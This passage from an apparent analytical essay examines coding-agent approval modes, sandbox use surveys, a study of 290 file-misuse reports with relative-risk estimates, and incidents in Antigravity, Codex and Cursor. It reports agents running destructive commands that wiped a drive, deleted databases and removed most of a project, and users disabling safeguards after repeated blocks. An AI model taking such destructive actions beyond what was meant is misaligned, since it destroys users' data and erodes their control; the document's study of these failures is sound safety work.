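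The surveys give some reason to doubt that people who delegate more also protect themselves more. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers gave their agents for 11 kinds of work with their use of ten safeguards, and found no statistically significant link in any of the 110 pairs. The survey could have missed weak links, and it measured autonomy in general rather than bypass mode, but Fisher's argument depends on a fairly strong link.

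Isolation isn't very common either. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, ran an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents.

| Use of a sandbox | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one in the past | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis recruited mainly through professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and a university course, and a third of the sample worked in security. Other developers may well use sandboxes less, but some people might have a sandbox without realising it, because Codex turns one on by default. The survey didn't ask about bypass mode, so developers who use that mode could work in more isolated environments than the rest.

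Among people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one, while 25.7% thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to require isolation, because most of these people hadn't decided against sandboxes. A tool that wouldn't start bypass mode without a sandbox would at least make them consider it. The sandbox would also have to be easy to set up, since current and former users complained about networking, file sharing and having to rebuild their working environment.

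Anthropic accepts much of Fisher's diagnosis but not the conclusion. It describes bypass mode as unsafe in most situations and sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, and offers auto mode as a compromise. A user can combine auto mode with limited credentials, which would give Bob most of Alice's protection without removing every check.

Credentials also protect only what is behind a login. An agent can delete a folder of photographs from the laptop it is running on without a password, so Alice still needs a sandbox or a backup for her local files.

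When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, 34% mentioned limits such as permissions and safeguards, and only 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo damage.

### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of file misuse dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report faults to a tool's developers.

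| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| GitHub issues | 205 |
| Social media | 31 |
| Product forums | 25 |
| Blog posts | 18 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 11 |

Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. These counts are weak evidence of which tool is safest, because they also depend on how many people use each one and where its users complain.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated ways to cause harm and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They read 100 reports themselves and wrote definitions of the causes. An AI agent then labelled the causes in all 290, and they reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

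The researchers traced 105 reports partly to the user's side of the approval process. In 80 of these, the user had turned on a mode that approved everything, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a good decision. Some reports had both problems. The tool's safeguards contributed to 218 reports and the model's mistakes to 168, and these groups could overlap with each other and with the 105.

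Zhong and colleagues think people use auto-approve mainly to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. On this view, users knowingly accept the risk. Many would then fall between the informed user and the merely persistent one, since they know the mode is risky but may not have prepared for an accident.

A similar process undermines sandboxes. In 41 reports, the sandbox suited the work poorly, for example because it blocked tests or builds or left important files exposed. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off entirely. They don't count how many users did so, but the finding is consistent with the complaints about Antigravity's sandbox.

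### Why 28% is not a measure of risk

The 80 reports with auto-approve are 28% of the total. This share doesn't show how many accidents auto-approve causes or whether it is safe, because it doesn't account for how much people used each mode.

Let e be the share of all agent sessions that ran with auto-approve. If the other 210 reports all came from sessions without it, and people reported problems equally often in both, the relative risk per session is

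(80 / 210) × (1 − e) / e

A session with auto-approve was about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a report as one without it if 20% of sessions used auto-approve, but only about 0.6 times as likely if 40% did. In the second case, auto-approve would look safer. Anthropic's usage data include both rates, 20% for new Claude Code users and 40% for experienced ones, but nobody has a comparable figure for all the tools in the study.

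The number 80 is also uncertain, because someone who writes "the agent deleted my files" may not mention the approval mode, and a person or model labelling the report then can't tell which mode was on. The last column of the table shows the figures if 50 of the other 210 reports also involved auto-approve.

| Sessions with auto-approve | Relative risk with 80 reports | Relative risk with 130 reports |
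|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 28% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The same reports are consistent with auto-approve being either somewhat protective or very dangerous. To narrow this down, researchers would need to know which mode was in use in every report and how many sessions ran in each mode, for the same tools and period.

According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share of people who used agents daily at work rose from 14% in its 2025 survey to 37% in April 2026. A rise in accidents over that year could simply reflect more users.

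Reporting is also uneven. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the user usually noticed the harm immediately, but in 8% of these cases the affected user never found out, and security researchers reported the problem instead. A user who lets an agent run overnight is probably less likely to notice a small loss than one who approves each command. Auto-approve could therefore cause some harm that is never reported publicly, while its most spectacular failures attract more attention than anything that happens in Manual mode.

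Even a good estimate of relative risk wouldn't show what would have happened with the prompts turned on. Some users would have approved the same command by hand. Others had probably turned on auto-approve because the task was large, and large tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

### A photographer's drive

Individual incidents can show what a user had agreed to, but they can't supply the missing rates. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described fairly mild incidents. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files.

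A much worse case happened in late 2025 to a Greek user of Google's Antigravity, whom the press called Tassos. He wanted a program that would let him rate photographs and sort them into folders. While fixing a problem with it, he needed to restart a server, which meant clearing the project's cache of temporary files. The agent ran a deletion command that wiped his entire D drive.

PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the user was running the agent in Turbo mode, which lets it run terminal commands without asking. The hurdle he had passed was therefore choosing that mode. He presumably knew that commands would run without his approval, but he seems not to have expected a command meant for one project to reach the rest of the drive. He asked the agent afterwards whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything there. The agent replied that he had not, although in practice he had given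 it permission to run any command, including that one.

TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes the user whose drive was deleted as a developer, but he told The Register, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he wasn't one and knew only a little web programming. Anyone who classified this incident from the TechRadar article alone would probably overestimate his expertise.

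When other users criticised him for choosing Turbo mode, Tassos replied that if such a mistake was possible, "the only option should be OFF". That goes too far, since someone working in an empty container risks little by using the mode, but his complaint is reasonable when applied to who was offered it. According to Windows Central, Google advertised Antigravity as "built for user trust" and suitable for hobbyists as well as professionals. Hobbyists are less likely than professionals to know that they should isolate an agent or how to do it.

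An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion. In their list of reports, Zhong and colleagues attribute it to an error in how the command handled quotation marks, which changed the folder it applied to. A professional could easily miss that in a long command, and someone with a little web programming experience would have been even less likely to notice it. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have been more useful.

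Tassos did meet one of the conditions for an informed user, because he had copies of most of his work on another drive. He may have kept them out of habit as a photographer rather than caution about agents, but they helped him more than understanding the warning after the fact would have.

Zhong and colleagues meant to exclude duplicates, but two entries in their list appear to describe this same deletion, one from his own post and one from a security article about it. One extra entry hardly changes the totals, but it shows how such a list can overcount famous accidents and miss ordinary ones.

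### Codex and full access

In July 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, many users reported that Codex had deleted their files without permission. Bruno Lemos, an engineer, said it had deleted his whole production database. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the problem and said it happened "most commonly" when users had given the system control of their computer without protections enabled. OpenAI advised users to restrict the app's access.

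These users had usually turned on Full access mode. The desktop app's warning for this mode mentions both unapproved edits and data loss, which is what happened. Users who started the command-line version with `--yolo` may never have seen a similar warning. OpenAI's explanation covers the cases as a group, so it doesn't show whether Lemos or Shumer used the desktop app or the command line.

"Most commonly" has the same weakness as the 28%, since it doesn't show how many people used Full access safely. But there is reason to blame the mode here, because Codex's default sandbox would have stopped a mistaken deletion before it reached the rest of the user's home folder.

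Lemos and Shumer both work with technology, so they probably knew that an agent with full access could delete files, but they may not have known that the risk had just changed. OpenAI had warned before the release that the new model might take dangerous actions on its own, but someone who had made Full access their default months earlier would have had no reason to reconsider it. That decision might have been sensible with the old model. A vendor could ask users to confirm the setting again when a new model behaves differently, but if it asked at every release, users would soon click through the prompt out of habit.

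### A protection turned off for one task

A Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection wanted the agent to clean up some duplicates, but Cursor's delete protection stopped it from deleting files. The user turned the protection off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

This user knew what the protection did and had a good reason to turn it off for that task. But the setting also applied to every other file in the project, and it stayed off after the task was finished. Permission to delete only the listed duplicates would have let the agent do the job without the user having to remember to turn anything back on.
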